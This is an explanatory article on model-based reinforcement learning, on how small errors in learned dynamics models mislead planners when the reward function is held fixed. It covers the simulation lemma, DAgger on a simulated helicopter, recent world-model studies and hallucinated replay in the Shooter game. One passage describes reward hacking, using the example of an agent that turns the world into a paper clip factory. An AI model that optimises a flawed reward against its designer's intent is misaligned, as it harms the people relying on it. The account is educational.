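# Planning failures from small errors in a learned model when the reward function is held fixed

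## How an agent plans with a learned model, and where the reward function enters

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. A program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and must find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict what its actions will do, and it plans with those predictions instead of trying everything out. This is useful because methods without a model may need a great many interactions with the environment before they find good behaviour, and real interactions can be expensive.

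An agent that plans with a learned model depends on the model's predictions. These are rarely exact, and the planner picks whatever scores best in the model, even if the high score comes from an error. Talvitie (2018) warns in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* that seemingly minor flaws in the model can lead to catastrophic failure, and shows that this can happen even when the reward function is correct in every situation that can really arise.

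### A corridor with five cells

A small example, adapted from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), introduces the vocabulary. A vertical corridor has five cells. The top and bottom cells are exits, and the episode ends when the agent enters either one. The three cells in between are numbered 1 to 3 from the top.

The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here its cell. The *actions* are up and down. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next. In the corridor the outcome of an action is certain, but in general each next state $s'$ has a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that depends only on the current state $s$ and the action $a$. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action. In the corridor it gives 1 for the step into the bottom exit and 0 for every other step.

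The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards weighted down by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that starts in cell 1 and walks straight down receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The discount factor keeps the return finite when the task never ends. Murphy also interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step, so roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps matter. This number, the *effective horizon*, is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

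A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the *value* of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return from starting there and following that policy. Under "always go down", cells 1, 2 and 3 have values 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Under a policy that flips a fair coin at every step, the values are 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67, because the agent often leaves at the top.

### The usual recipe

The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it collects examples of states, actions and the states that followed, and fits a function to them. This function is the *dynamics model*, also called a "transition model" or, in recent work, a "world model".

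The planner also needs a reward function. Often the designer supplies one, and it stays fixed while the dynamics model changes. Otherwise the agent separately fits a *reward model* to the rewards it has received. Talvitie observes that work on model learning commonly ignores the reward function or takes it as given. Murphy, for example, assumes a known reward function when he explains why model-based learning should converge, and says that learning it as well would be "trivial". Talvitie accepts that treating the reward function separately from the dynamics model does no harm if the agent can learn an accurate dynamics model. He is concerned about a *misspecified model class*, a set of candidate models that contains no perfectly accurate one, and he considers such misspecification inevitable in any interesting problem.

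The agent plans using the learned model and the reward function. It may plan at the moment of decision, looking ahead from its current state, taking one action, and then planning again. Or it may plan in the background, generating imaginary experience from the model and training a policy on it. Both methods use *rollouts*, in which the model predicts the next state from some starting state, then takes that prediction as input for the next one, and so on. The reward function scores the predicted state at each step, and after the first step, any of these states may be one that the environment would not have produced.

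### One-ply Monte Carlo planning

Talvitie bases his analysis on one of the simplest planners, one-ply Monte Carlo. It compares only the possible next moves ("one-ply") and estimates their values by random sampling ("Monte Carlo"). From the current state, it works as follows.

1. Take one of the available actions in the model.
2. Continue the rollout for a fixed number of steps with a simple rollout policy, most often one that picks actions at random.
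3. Add up the discounted rewards along the way.
4. Repeat this many times for the same action and average the returns.
5. Do the same for every other action, then carry out the action with the highest average in the real environment.

The agent then observes where it has ended up and repeats the process. In cell 2 of the corridor, with an exact model and long rollouts, "down" averages 0.60 and "up" averages 0.15, so the agent goes down. It also chooses correctly in the other two cells. Because the moves after the first are random, all the estimates are lower than what a sensible agent would earn, but here the order of the actions stays the same.

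Talvitie bounds how much worse this planner can do than any other policy. The bound has two parts. One covers the finite number of rollouts and the shortcomings of the rollout policy, and would remain even with a perfect model. The other is $4/(1-\gamma)$ times the average error in the values the model gives the rollout policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that multiplier is 400, so a good plan needs quite accurate values.

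### The simulation lemma

When a model's predictions are nearly right, the standard result for limiting the gap between a policy's value in the model and its value in the environment is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the conditions. The environment and the model share the same states, actions and discount factor. For a given state and action, take the difference between the true and the predicted probability of each possible next state, and add up the absolute values. The sum is the L1 error. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 for a prediction that does not overlap with the truth at all, so an error of $e$ means that the model puts a share $e/2$ of the probability in the wrong place. Suppose that this error never exceeds $e$, that rewards lie between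 0 and $R_{\max}$, and that the planner uses the true reward function. Then for every policy and every starting state

$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, e\, R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V$ is the value in the environment and $\hat V$ the value in the model.

In the formula, $e/2$ is the most probability the model can misplace at each step. Each unit of misplaced probability can change the value by at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the return of an agent that earns the maximum reward forever. The same mistake can recur at every step, and summing its discounted effects gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The $\gamma$ in the numerator appears because a wrong prediction affects rewards only from the next step on.

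If $\gamma = 0.99$, $e = 0.02$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the numerator is 0.0198, the denominator is 0.0002, and the bound is 99. No policy can have a value above 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for a model that misplaces one per cent of the probability at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same model has a bound of 0.9 and the maximum possible value is 10, which makes the bound much more useful.

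Model error can hurt planning more than evaluation. Lobel and Parr point out that the loss from planning can be twice the value error, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one that looks best. Doubling the bound of 99 gives 198, which is more than the agent can lose. The bound is this high partly because its proof allows the model to misplace more probability at every step until the total exceeds one. Lobel and Parr prove a tight bound, which comes to just under 50 for the same numbers.

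If the agent also learns the reward function, with an error of at most $e_R$ anywhere, the standard bound gains a second term, $e_R/(1-\gamma)$. An $e_R$ of 0.02 adds only 2 to the 99. From this comparison, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward error is not severe next to model error. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses the lemma in the same form.

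The survey's conclusion follows from the formula, but the true reward function enters the formula only as the constant $R_{\max}$, so the bound does not depend on which states earn a high reward and which earn none. The lemma also assumes that the reward function has a value on every state the model can produce, because the model and the environment share one set of states. Talvitie distinguishes the *reachable states*, which some behaviour can bring about in the real environment, from a larger set containing everything the model might generate. Rewards can be observed only in reachable states.

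A version of the lemma in Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, makes it possible to see what the constant covers up. Before any bounding, the difference between the two values is exactly $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of

$$\sum_{s'} \big[\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, \hat V(s')$$

over the states and actions that the policy meets in the environment, where $\hat P$ is the model's prediction. Take a next state $s'$ that cannot occur. Its true probability is zero, so its contribution is $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V(s')$, and $\hat V(s')$ includes the reward that the reward function happens to give in an impossible state. To arrive at the bound, one replaces $\hat V$ by its largest possible value everywhere. The lemma is therefore true whatever the reward function does on impossible states, but it yields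 the same number for a harmless assignment and for a ruinous one.

### Three sources of trouble

A plan may lead into parts of the environment where the agent has collected no data to correct the model's predictions. Data aggregation (DAgger) is meant to address this by repeatedly adding what the current policy encounters to the training data. Errors may also grow along a rollout, because each prediction starts from the previous prediction rather than from a real state. Finally, the rollout may contain states that no behaviour could bring about, and the planner still applies the reward function to them.

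The last of these is the least familiar. To illustrate it with the corridor, let the state be a picture of five squares in a strip, with the agent's cell black and the others white. Only five of the 32 ways to colour the strip are reachable. Suppose the learned model predicts all six transitions (three cells, two actions) correctly except for one square. When the agent goes up from cell 1, the model correctly predicts that the top square turns black, but it also predicts that the bottom one does. The strip then shows the agent at both exits, so the rollout ends.

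Two reward functions that are both correct in the real corridor can give this strip different rewards. One gives 1 whenever a step turns the bottom square black, and the other gives 1 only if the bottom square is then the only black one. They always give the same reward in the real corridor, so more reward data from it would not have helped anyone choose between them. With the second function, the flawed model yields exactly the right values and the agent walks down. With the first, going up from cell 1 scores 1 in the model and going down scores 0.68, so the agent leaves by the top exit and collects nothing, when it could have had 0.81. Talvitie notes more generally that even a provided, "perfect" reward function may assign any value to a state outside the reachable set.

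The model in this example predicts 29 of 30 squares correctly, which is a small error by the measures practitioners commonly train on. By the lemma's measure, however, the one faulty transition has an L1 error of 2, the maximum. Jiang thinks this mismatch explains much of the poor reputation of learned models. Deep-learning systems usually predict a single next state and minimise its distance from the true one, but a small distance does not guarantee a small L1 error. He points to evidence that models trained on raw pixels easily generate configurations the real system can never produce. He argues that a small distance is good enough when the value function in the model is smooth, so that similar states have similar values. In the corridor, smoothness depends on the reward function. The faulty strip differs from the correct one by one square, but the first reward function gives one of them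 the highest reward and the other the lowest, while the second gives both 0.

This problem is easy to confuse with a badly chosen reward. Murphy's example of a badly chosen reward is an imaginary agent that is rewarded for each paper clip and turns the whole world into a paper clip factory, because its user left out the constraints that mattered. The agent succeeds by its reward function, but that function is wrong about states the agent can reach. This is usually called *reward hacking*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally separates it from *model exploitation*, in which a plan or policy scores well because of the model's errors and does badly in reality. In reward hacking, the environment is fixed, and a pair of policies rank in opposite orders under the reward function the agent optimises and the one its designer meant. In model exploitation, the reward function is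 fixed, and the policies rank in opposite orders under the learned transition model and the true one.

Model exploitation can happen without impossible states. If the model had predicted that going up from cell 1 leads to the bottom exit, the agent would have made the same mistake with either reward function. When the model predicts impossible states, the outcome also depends on how the reward function scores them, which no real experience can check. In practice, one can tell model exploitation from reward hacking by running the plan and adding up the real rewards. An agent that hacks a bad reward function still scores well by it in the real environment, whereas the agent in the corridor scores 0 under the same function that gave its plan a 1.

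## Helicopter control: accurate training predictions, poor flight, and data aggregation

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed what happens when a plan leads to states with hardly any data. They tested a remedy that is still in use, data aggregation, on a simulated helicopter. The models are linear and tiny by 2026 standards, but the analysis is still useful because it shows how a model with a small training error can produce a bad controller.

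"System identification" is the control engineering term for fitting a dynamics model. "Agnostic" means the analysis also covers a misspecified model class. Ross and Bagnell use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so the agent tries to minimize the discounted total. They assume the cost function is known and keep it fixed throughout.

### Why a good fit can fly badly

If an expert flies a manoeuvre and the agent records the transitions, all the data lie close to the expert's trajectory, and the fitted model predicts well there. Further away it extrapolates, sometimes too optimistically. For instance, it might predict that a steep bank corrects itself within a second. The planner then includes steep banking in the plan because the model predicts little loss of reward. In flight, the helicopter does not recover from the bank and drifts further from the data, where the predictions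 are even worse.

Optimistic and pessimistic errors may be equally common in the model, but they affect the plan differently. The planner minimizes total cost, so it favours plans that go through places where the model underestimates cost. Ross and Bagnell therefore expect the worst case to be likely in practice.

The cost function is correct and would assign a high cost to the real tumble if the model predicted it. For hovering, the expert controller in the experiments comes from a method that assumes a quadratic cost, which grows with the square of the deviation from the target. Such a cost is reasonable even for states that no flight could produce. Impossible states, which ruined the plan in the corridor, should therefore matter little here, and the helicopter gets into trouble in states it can really reach.

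### The bound for fitting once

Ross and Bagnell first analyse the simplest procedure, which they call Batch. The agent draws transitions from a fixed *exploration distribution* $\nu$ over states and actions, fits a model, plans once and flies the resulting policy. The distribution might come from watching an expert, from watching an expert with noise added to the controls, or from sampling all states and actions evenly.

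The simulation lemma needs a limit on the model's error in every state. Batch comes with a guarantee that needs only the average L1 error over $\nu$, which is closer to what a practitioner can check. In exchange, the guarantee contains a factor for the mismatch between the places where the data come from and the places where a policy goes:

$$c_\nu^{\pi} = \sup_{s,a} \frac{D_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}.$$

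Here $D_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of (discounted) time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$ in the real environment. A factor of 10 means that some state-action pair is ten times as common under the policy as in the data. The factor is never below 1, because both distributions sum to 1.

Write $J$ for a policy's real expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ for the learned policy and $\pi'$ for any policy one wants to compare it with. Then

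$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi') + \epsilon_{oc} + \frac{c_\nu^{\hat\pi} + c_\nu^{\pi'}}{2}\, H\, \epsilon, \qquad H = \frac{\gamma\, C_{\text{range}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$\epsilon_{oc}$ is how much $\pi'$ outperforms $\hat\pi$ inside the model, so it is at most zero if the planner has solved its problem perfectly. $C_{\text{range}}$ is the difference between the highest and lowest cost of a step, and $\epsilon$ is the average L1 error over $\nu$. The proof applies the simulation lemma twice, once to each policy, and each application contributes half of $H$ times the error.

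An invented example shows how the learned policy's factor affects the guarantee. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let costs run from 0 to 1. Then $H$ is 90, and the total discounted costs of two policies can differ by at most 10. Suppose the model has an average error of 0.002, which means it misplaces a tenth of one per cent of the probability. The comparison policy stays near the data and has a factor of 2. If the learned policy also had a factor of 2, and planning added no further loss, the guaranteed loss would be at most $2 \times 90 \times 0.002 = 0.36$, which is useful because it is far below the maximum of 10.

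Now suppose the learned policy spends a fifth of its time on one combination of state and action that accounts for 2 in 10,000 training examples. Its factor is $0.2/0.0002 = 1000$, and the bound rises to about 90, nine times the largest possible loss. The model's prediction for this combination may in fact be completely wrong, with an L1 error of 2, but that would add only 0.0004 to the average error. Someone who checks the model on held-out data from the same source would hardly notice.

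The factor for the comparison policy is unavoidable, because no method can be expected to match a policy that spends most of its time where the agent rarely collected data. The main drawback of Batch is the factor for the learned policy. It is unknown before planning, so a guarantee given in advance has to cover every policy the planner might return. Sampling states and actions uniformly limits the worst case, but the factor can still be as large as the number of states times the number of actions, and the agent needs a way to put the system into any state. If the data come only from running an existing controller, the factor has no upper limit, and the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than the old one.

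More data of the same kind removes only the error that comes from having a small sample. If the model class is misspecified, some error remains, and the same factor multiplies it.

### The origin of DAgger in imitation learning

The fix comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a similar mismatch. A program trained on the expert's states makes a mistake with some small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. One mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has learned nothing and errs again. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow as $T^2\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and $T$ is 100, the expected number can be as high as 10, compared with 0.1 if the error rate stayed constant.

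Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act and asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached. It adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains and repeats. The extra cost then grows as $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now measured on the data DAgger has gathered and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert recovers quickly, $u$ is small, but in the worst case it grows with $T$, which removes DAgger's advantage.

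Ross and colleagues tested data aggregation (DAgger) on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A learner trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more of them, because they were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With an earlier iterative method, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it stopped falling after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the learner trained only on the expert's play had no examples of Mario standing right against one and often got stuck there. The DAgger learner also got stuck at first, but it then received the expert's action for that situation.

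### DAgger for dynamics models

Ross and Bagnell extend the idea from policies to models. The environment supplies the correct next state, so no expert has to label the data.

1. Start with some initial model and plan with it to get a first policy.
2. Collect new transitions in the real system. For each one, toss a fair coin. On heads, run the current policy from the start, stop with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and record the last transition. On tails, draw a state and action from the exploration distribution $\nu$ and record what follows.
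3. Add the new transitions to all earlier ones.
4. Refit the model on the whole collection.
5. Plan again with the refitted model and the same cost function, and return to step 2.

The two halves of the data correct different errors. Data from the current policy reveal where the model is too optimistic. If the planner chose a steep bank because the model predicted a quick recovery, the next batch will contain steep banks without a quick recovery. The exploration data keep the model from being too pessimistic about good behaviour that the current policy does not show. Ideally, they come from states a near-optimal policy would visit. In practice, an expert's flights or the desired trajectory can substitute for that policy.

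The first half is also the reason why the factor for the learned policy drops out of the bound. Let $e_\pi$ be the model's average error on the flights of the policy planned with it, and $e_\nu$ its average error on the exploration data. The model can misjudge the learned policy's cost by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}H e_\pi$. This needs no mismatch factor, because the data come from that very policy. For the comparison policy the limit is $\tfrac{1}{2}H c_\nu^{\pi'} e_\nu$. As $c_\nu^{\pi'}$ is at least 1, the two together are at most

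$$c_\nu^{\pi'}\, H\; \frac{e_\pi + e_\nu}{2},$$

and the fraction is simply the average error on the mixed data of that round.

There is a catch. The agent collects those data after fitting the model, so a good fit to the earlier data does not make this error small. Refitting helps with the flights just recorded, but it also changes the policy, which may then fly somewhere new. The argument therefore needs a result from online learning, the study of prediction when the data keep changing. Let $L_i(M)$ be the loss of a model $M$ on the data of round $i$, and $M_i$ the model in use at that round. A method is *no-regret* if

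$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(M_i) \;-\; \min_{M}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(M)$$

shrinks to zero, or below, as the number of rounds $N$ grows. The first term is the average loss of the models actually used, each on data it had not yet been fitted to. The second is the average loss of the best single model, chosen with hindsight. The definition allows the data to change in any way at all, even as an opponent would change them, so it also covers data that depend on the previous model. Refitting on everything so far is a method known as Follow-the-Leader, which is no-regret for suitable losses. The regret typically falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

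With enough rounds, the average error of the models used is close to the error of the best model in the class on the aggregated data. The final bound is the Batch bound with $c_\nu^{\pi'}$ replacing the average of the two factors and the best model's error plus the regret replacing $\epsilon$. In the invented example, it guarantees a loss of at most about 0.36 whichever states the learned policies visit, as long as some model in the class reaches an error of 0.002 on the aggregated data.

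The L1 error usually cannot be the training loss, because a recorded transition contains only one outcome, not the probabilities of all possible outcomes. Ross and Bagnell therefore also state the bound for losses that an agent can minimise from samples, such as the negative log-likelihood. For linear models, minimising the negative log-likelihood amounts to linear regression.

The guarantee applies to the best policy across all iterations, or to one chosen from them at random. The last policy often performs as well, but this is guaranteed only if the policies converge. The bound also still contains $H$ and the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$. For dynamics models, DAgger removes the mismatch but not the quadratic growth with the horizon, which it can remove in imitation learning.

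### A good policy or a poor model class

Ross and Bagnell guarantee that if the planner works well and the exploration distribution is good, either DAgger finds a good policy or no model in the class has low error on the aggregated data. In the second case, the agent needs a better model class. Batch has no such guarantee, since it can end with low training error and a bad policy.

If the helicopter still flies badly after many rounds, an engineer can help diagnose the problem by checking the model's error on the aggregated data. If the error is high, collecting more data of the same kind will not help.

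If Talvitie is right that misspecification is inevitable in interesting problems, the second outcome is the normal one, and the bound depends on how much error remains. In the example, a best achievable error of 0.05, or 2.5 per cent of misplaced probability, raises the bound to 9 out of a possible 10. DAgger also collects only transitions from real states, so the model does not learn what should follow a state from its own rollout. Talvitie trains on hallucinated states as well for this reason. Even with DAgger's data, a reward function that is correct in every real state can misjudge an impossible one.

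### The helicopter experiments

The simulator came from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng (2005). It describes the helicopter's state with 21 continuous numbers, and the controller sets four control inputs. Ross and Bagnell compared DAgger with Batch under three exploration distributions: small random deviations around the desired trajectory, an expert controller's flights, and the same expert's flights with noise added to its controls. They computed the expert controller by approximating the true dynamics with a linear model around the desired trajectory and solving for the best controller for that model.

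They also compared it with Abbeel and Ng's own method, which resembles DAgger. It fits a model to expert demonstrations, flies the best policy for that model, adds the new flights to the data and refits. However, the expert contributes only to the first round, so after 50 rounds of equal size the expert's flights make up 2 per cent of the data. A perfectly accurate model would still fit those flights, but a misspecified one cannot fit everything, and the fit favours the region with the most data. The model can then become poor where good flying takes place, and nothing in the method leads the planner back there. DAgger prevents this by splitting the data evenly between the expert's flights and those of the learned policies.

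In the first task, the helicopter had to hover for 20 seconds (400 steps) while random forces and torques disturbed it. The model was linear in the deviation from the hover state and in the change of the controls. The controls took effect immediately in one version of the task and after a one-step delay in the other. No model based on the current state alone can represent this delay, so the model class was certainly misspecified in the delayed version. Each method received 100 transitions per round, for 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it.

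DAgger beat Batch in both versions with every exploration distribution, and it needed less data to reach a good policy. It eventually did well with all three distributions in each version, while Batch did well with only one. Abbeel and Ng's method improved on the initial policy and then levelled off. A model-free method made only small gains with 100 samples per round.

DAgger also ended up outperforming the expert, although the expert's linear model came from the true dynamics. That model was accurate near the hover state, but noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from that state. DAgger fitted its linear model to the states that actually occurred. When no model in the class is accurate in every state, the best one depends on which states the policy visits.

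The second task was the nose-in funnel, in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis at constant speed with its nose pointing inwards. It had to complete four circles, with noise but without delay. Here the agent fitted a separate linear correction for each time step and received 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds. The initial model could not produce the manoeuvre. DAgger did well and again beat Batch with all three exploration distributions, while Abbeel and Ng's method improved only slightly.

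Ross and Bagnell averaged all the curves over 20 repetitions and gave every method the same random seeds, so the differences are unlikely to be due to luck. Every method also used the same cost function, so the main explanation for why one controller flew and another did not is the data. The main limitation is that all the experiments were run in a simulator. DAgger has to fly its early, bad policies to learn from them, and in the hover task the program ended a training flight once the helicopter strayed too far. On a real helicopter, those flights could be the most expensive part of the method.

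### Data aggregation today

In his 2025 overview, Murphy lists DAgger among the methods that move an agent from learning on a fixed dataset to learning by interaction. DAgger has had mixed results when applied to modern world models.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, tested what they call a direct adaptation of DAgger. Their world model predicts a compressed description of the next camera image. The planner adjusts a sequence of actions by gradient descent through the model to minimise the distance between the predicted final description and that of a goal image. This distance serves as the cost function and stays fixed. In the adaptation, a simulator executes the planned actions, and the model trains further on the states that actually result.

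With the extra data, the gradient planner's success rate stayed at 76 per cent in a task of pushing an object into place and at 80 per cent in a navigation task with a wall, but rose from 68 to 88 per cent in a maze. The cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences and repeatedly refines the best ones, reached 92, 82 and 92 per cent on the same tasks with the original model. Agrawal and colleagues also measured how much better plans performed in the model than in the simulator. This gap was large for the gradient planner, and the extra data did not reduce it, so they conclude that missing data are not necessarily the cause. Training on slightly altered inputs, chosen to make the model's error as large as possible, worked much better (92, 96 and 98 per cent) and needed no simulator.

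Under the 2012 guarantee, a persistent gap suggests either that the model class cannot fit the planner's trajectories or that the experiment did not meet one of the guarantee's conditions. The guarantee requires an even share of exploration data, which the adaptation does not prescribe, and enough rounds for the regret to become small.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, put much more weight on the data. They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but does not match reality, and they argue that it comes mainly from thin data coverage. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video of 200 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, locomotion and arcade games, and held out another 10 tasks.

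They distinguish three kinds of failure. The part of the model that compresses images may already misrepresent the scene, for example by giving an unfamiliar maze the walls of a maze from the training data. The prediction may not depend on the agent's action. A rollout may also drift into impossible events, such as a ball in Pong that jumps back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang compute three warning signals to predict these failures without labels. The first turns a predicted state into an image, compresses the image again and measures how much has changed. The second measures how much a prediction still changes during the last steps of its computation, and the third measures how much predictions differ between random seeds. They divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout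 error. All three were also better than motion alone at identifying tasks in which the model ignores actions. They had almost no advantage at identifying drifting rollouts, where they scored 0.92 to 0.94 and motion alone scored 0.93, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The first signal then guides data collection. The planner searches the model for action sequences with high predicted hallucination, the agent executes the top-ranked one in the real task, and the model trains further on the result. This method therefore collects data where the model is likely to be wrong, whereas DAgger collects it where the current policy goes when minimizing its cost function. Hansen and Wang compared the method with other ways of collecting 50 trajectories per task. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the agent performs when it plans with the resulting model.

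| Data for further training | 10 new tasks | 10 familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.163 | 0.316 |
| Random actions | 0.228 | 0.286 |
| Guided by predicted hallucination | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 | 0.355 |
| Human play | 0.362 | 0.384 |
| All of these combined | 0.390 | 0.308 |

On the new tasks, the guided data raised the score to about 90 per cent of what expert or human data achieved. This was a little over half of the possible gain over the score without further training. Random data made planning worse than no new data. Expert data did better than guided data, which fits the 2012 advice to explore where good policies go. Hansen and Wang similarly reason that tasks have goals, so planning mostly needs accuracy in the narrow region that leads to them.

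The differences are small for a test with 30 episodes behind each number in the table, three per task. On the familiar tasks, the model trained on all the data combined scored below the one trained on data from an agent that did nothing, which is hard to explain except by chance or some quirk of training. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings carry over to models with billions of parameters or to real robots. Unlike the helicopter's cost function, the reward predictor in their model is learned, so a better score may not come from better dynamics alone.

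The choice of planner explains part of the apparent contradiction between the two recent results. Hansen and Wang plan with the cross-entropy method, and Agrawal and colleagues found almost no gap between model and simulator with that planner. Thin coverage in the training data may cause most of the problem for a planner that samples whole action sequences, but only part of it for one that follows the model's gradients.

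## The Shooter game with moving bullseyes: small errors that grow during rollouts

Data aggregation improved the helicopter's model in states the helicopter could really reach. In Shooter, a small video game, states that occur only in the model's own rollouts make planning useless, even though the model predicts almost every pixel correctly and the reward function is known and correct. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) analysed this failure and tested a way of training the model on its own mistakes.

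### Rules of the game

A spaceship at the bottom of the screen moves left and right and fires bullets upward. The agent loses 1 point for every shot. There are three targets near the top, each marked with a white dot, the bullseye. A bullet that hits a target makes it explode and earns 10 points, or 20 if it hits in the bullseye's column. The game is easy to control, but the state is the whole screen, and the ship, bullets and targets can be arranged in a great many ways.

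In this version of the game, the bullseyes move back and forth across their targets instead of staying still as they do in the original. When a bullseye is in the centre, predicting whether it will go left or right next requires both the current image and the previous one, but Talvitie's model receives only the current one. It predicts each pixel separately from the 7×7 block of pixels around it. No model of this kind can predict the bullseyes reliably, but the input is enough to predict every other pixel perfectly. The flaw seems minor, because an agent that ignored the bullseyes could still earn 10 points for each hit.

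### From a misplaced dot to missing targets

Suppose each target is three columns wide and its bullseye moves one column per step. From the centre, the bullseye is equally likely to move left or right. A model with the lowest possible one-step error then gives each outer pixel a 50 per cent chance of turning white. A real target always has one bullseye, but because the model draws the two pixels separately, it produces one bullseye in half of all cases, two in a quarter and none in a quarter.

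The next prediction starts from that image. The training data contain no target with two bullseyes or none, so the model's predictions around such a target are little better than guesses. The model may get pixels wrong, such as those at the target's edge, that it would predict perfectly from a real image. Each prediction depends on pixels up to three positions away, so the errors can spread farther with every step. In Talvitie's example, the model ends up giving a target a low probability of lasting more than a few steps.

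The fixed reward function makes this worse in a different way than in the corridor, where it rewarded an impossible state. Talvitie notes that a person who knows the rules would write a function that checks the three target positions for explosions and subtracts 1 whenever the action is "shoot". The penalty depends only on the action, so it applies to every shot in every rollout. The reward for a hit requires an explosion in the predicted image, and a target that has dissolved before the bullet arrives cannot explode, so firing in such a rollout only loses points.

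Much of the damage comes from sampling each pixel separately. A model that sampled each target as a whole could not predict the bullseye's direction either, but it would always produce a possible image, so the rollout would only get the bullseye's position wrong.

### Why more real data do not help

DAgger's guarantee requires a near-optimal planner, and the one-ply Monte Carlo planner is far from that. Talvitie (2015), in *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning*, showed that DAgger may perform poorly with such a planner and derived a variant for it, DAgger-MC. The planner scores each move by simulating random actions after it, so the model must be accurate in the states that random play reaches. DAgger instead collects data by following the agent's own policy. DAgger-MC adds random rollouts in the real environment, starting from states reached by the current policy or drawn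 from the exploration distribution.

This works well when the bullseyes don't move. When they do, the training inputs are still all real screens, and collecting more of them will never add an example of a target with two bullseyes. Even with the lowest one-step error possible for its class, the model can be useless for planning.

Another model in the same class makes the same errors on real screens but gives sensible predictions when its input is an impossible screen. Its rollouts recover, and the planner can use them. One-step error on real screens does not distinguish between the two models.

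### Training on hallucinated states

To train the model that recovers, Talvitie starts it and the environment in the same real state and gives both the same actions. At each step, the training example pairs the model's own state, even if it could not occur in the game, with the next real state. If the model has drawn two bullseyes, it is trained to predict the next real image, which has an intact target and one bullseye.

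With this training, the model can recover fully from its errors in the three-column illustration. A bullseye that has just left the centre is on the left or the right, and it returns to the centre from either side. The correct next prediction is therefore a bullseye in the centre, even if the model has just predicted two bullseyes, none, or one on the wrong side. The model will still often be wrong when a bullseye leaves the centre, but each error lasts one step.

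*Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014) introduced the method as *hallucinated replay* and tested it on Mini-Golf, a game with images of 20×3 black or white pixels. The agent must choose the right moment to hit a ball, which knocks down a wall, bounces back and then has to cross a pit with a sliding cover. The model predicted each pixel from a 7×3 block in the two previous images, but it needed a 9×3 block to tell whether the ball was about to bounce. With models trained only on real experience, the agent played no better than random. With hallucinated replay, it played almost perfectly, although the models' one-step predictions were no more accurate, and in one variant were much less accurate. Small neural networks gave very similar results, so the effect does not depend on one type of model.

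A variation of Mini-Golf resembles the game with moving bullseyes. Talvitie gave the model a wide enough view to predict the game perfectly, then added a column of blinking lights at the edge of the image. One light was on at a time, in a pattern the model could not predict from two images. The lights did not affect the ball, and the agent could have ignored them. In rollouts, however, the model predicted several lights on at once or none, then mispredicted the neighbouring pixels, and the errors spread to the ball. Planning again failed without hallucinated replay and worked with it.

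### Hallucinated one-step error

Hallucinated replay came without a guarantee. The 2017 analysis supplies one for deterministic environments, where each state and action has only one possible next state. Write $\sigma(s,a)$ for that next state. Now run one sequence of actions in the environment and the model, beginning in the same state, and let $s_t$ and $z_t$ be the real state and the model's state at step $t$. The *hallucinated one-step error* at step $t$ is

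$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - \hat P(\sigma(s_t,a_t) \mid z_t, a_t)\,\big],$$

the average probability that the model misses the next real state when it starts from its own. The ordinary one-step error $e_t$ has the same form, with $s_t$ in place of $z_t$.

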